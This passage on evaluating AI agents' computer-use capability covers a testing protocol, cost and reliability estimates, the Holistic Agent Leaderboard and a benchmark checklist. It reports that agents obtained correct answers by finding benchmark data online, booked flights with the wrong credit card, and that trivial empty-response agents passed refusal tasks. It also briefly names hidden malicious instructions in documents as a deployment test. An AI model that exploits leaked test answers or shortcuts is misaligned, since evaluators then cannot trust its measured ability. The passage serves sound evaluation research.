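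### A protocol for testing agentic capability

Evaluators could test the disputed claims about computer use with a protocol like this:

1. Fix the task, the starting state and the scorer. Describe the outcome the user wants, without naming buttons or commands, and check the final state.
2. Run every model with every interface: prepared functions, a shell and a screen. Use at least two harnesses for each, because a single harness may happen to suit one model.
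3. Publish the allowed actions, the accounts and permissions, and the limits on time, steps and money.
4. Run each combination several times, and report pass^k and the cost per success along with the average.
5. Count every human approval, hint and rescue.
6. Read the logs for workarounds, and give the score both with and without them.
7. Include software that the model can't have met in training.

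The last item is the only one that tests the defenders' learning argument. An evaluator could commission a small booking program with its own vocabulary and conventions, keep it private, and provide both a screen and a complete set of functions. Agents would then do twenty tasks in it, carrying notes from each to the next. If an agent learns, it should use fewer resources and fail less often on the later tasks. Swapping two buttons halfway through would add Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation.

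Evaluators should report budgets because the comparison between an agent and a person can depend on them. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that amount, and the person is better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Testing at only one budget would not have shown where people became cheaper.

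The full protocol would be expensive. Running 40 tasks five times each for every combination of three models, three interfaces and two harnesses takes 3,600 runs. At the costs reported for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the total would be about $28,000 if every run cost as much as StateAct's and $259,000 if every run cost as much as the screenshot agent's.

Hardy and colleagues offer a way to decide what to cut. In their model, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark, with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, is

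$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ comes from models suiting particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ comes from models suiting particular harnesses, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by $n_i$, so the harness term $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ stays the same.

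For Online-Mind2Web, the web-navigation benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to rank models at web navigation should therefore cut tasks before harnesses. An evaluator ranking finished products can cut harnesses first, since each product comes with its own.

### What existing standards already cover

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closest to this protocol at scale. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs, for about $40,000. They recorded costs and published the logs. On Online-Mind2Web they compared two harnesses, SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which drives the browser through an automation library. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a test with either harness alone would have favoured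 one company. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 for the benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their scores were only two points apart.

Reading the logs changed how some scores should be interpreted. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents got the correct answer by finding the benchmark's data or a paper online. Kapoor and colleagues dropped the results from a harness for customer-service tasks after finding that it contained examples from the test. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Scoring only the outcome gives such an agent a zero, the same as an agent that declined to answer.

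The leaderboard falls short of the protocol mainly in its comparisons. It covers most benchmarks with only one or two harnesses, and it wasn't designed to compare different interfaces to the same software. Hardy and colleagues, who reanalysed a later and larger version of the data, note that repeated runs of the same combination are rare. The leaderboard also uses public benchmarks, so it can't show how agents handle software they have never seen.

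The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covers the first item of the protocol in much more detail. It requires task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question, and outcome validity, meaning that a passing score indicates success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and limitations in how all ten reported results.

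The airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o. OSWorld has a milder version of this problem: an agent that called every task impossible would pass about 8%. Running such a trivial agent costs almost nothing, so evaluators should report its score alongside every score they publish.

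Several of the checks apply to desktop tasks. Evaluators should clear all traces of the previous task, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach and avoid live websites that may change. A scorer that inspects the final state should accept every successful state and check for changes nobody asked for. The task-validity condition is also a reason to discount workarounds when the test is meant to measure how well an agent uses the screen.

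Other researchers have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own tests of research agents and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. Evaluators can use a checklist like this to establish whether one benchmark is sound, but somebody has to test the agents with another harness or interface to find out whether the ranking would change.

### One headline number or a profile

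People who have to act on an evaluation often want one number, because a regulator needs a threshold and a buyer needs a ranking. A single scale can also show progress after models approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks. METR's time-horizon estimates run from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range that a percentage score on a fixed set of tasks could not show.

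A common scale also has some statistical support. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their pooled estimate of each model's ability also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a plain average of scores did (0.79 versus 0.46 on a scale of rank agreement from −1 to 1), though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. A profile can fail, as in Ali and colleagues' study, where the nine scores from the bank's panel mostly repeated one impression.

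A single number averages over differences people need to know about. Suppose one agent completes 90% of tasks through a shell and 30% through a screen, while another completes 60% through each. Both average 60%, but a company whose booking system can only be used through a screen should choose the second, and a company that automates its servers should choose the first. Zhou and colleagues report a real case, in which models tied on commands but differed at the screen. Hardy and colleagues say their pooled estimate doesn't prove that one general agentic capability exists. They also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings, which is a problem for score thresholds.

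A profile of separate measurements is the better default, provided each has its own evidence. For a computer-use agent, it could give the success rate for each interface, pass^3, the cost per success, human interventions per task, the share of passes that used a workaround, and the change in performance between the first and twentieth task in unfamiliar software. All of these can be measured without a panel's opinion. Anyone who needs a headline figure can pick the measurement that fits the decision and report it with the model, harness, interface and access.

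### Risk evaluations and deployment evaluations

Which entry to use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A risk assessment should measure the most a model could do, so it should use the strongest interface and harness that a capable user, or the agent itself, could plausibly obtain. If a model completes 30% of tasks through a screen and 80% through a shell, the assessment should use the 80% figure. In incidents in 2026, agents reached real systems through code and networks, so an evaluator who equated agency with skill at using a screen could rate a dangerous agent as harmless.

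If an evaluator tries ten harnesses and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. METR avoids this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small set of development tasks, then measuring on a separate, larger set. A risk evaluation should also report what a model can access separately from its ability. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a time horizon and separately stated that there were no risk-critical changes in affordances. If the developer later connects the same model to the open internet, the estimate of its ability may still hold, but evaluators need to revisit their judgement about risk.

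A deployment evaluation should test an agent with the interface it will have in use, even if it would perform better with another. A hospital that will give an agent one old records program and no shell should test it in that program, with the permissions and approvals that staff will use. The results should also include how often the agent asked for human help. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks but asks for help on half of them may save less time than one that completes 85% alone, though a cautious hospital may still prefer it.

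Ali and colleagues recommend that organisations check some conditions before looking at any score. An agent must pass tests of authorisation, audit records and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, and strong performance elsewhere can't make up for failing one. They also recommend labelling each tool beforehand by whether its effects are reversible, because searching a database isn't equivalent to sending a payment. They aim for the least autonomy that reliably gets the work done. An organisation that follows this advice may find that a workflow with fixed steps is enough and choose the less agentic system.

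A deployment result also goes out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its memory between sessions changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. The records program may get an update, or the vendor may replace the model. The hospital should rerun its tests after any such change, and also on a fixed schedule to catch changes that nobody noticed.
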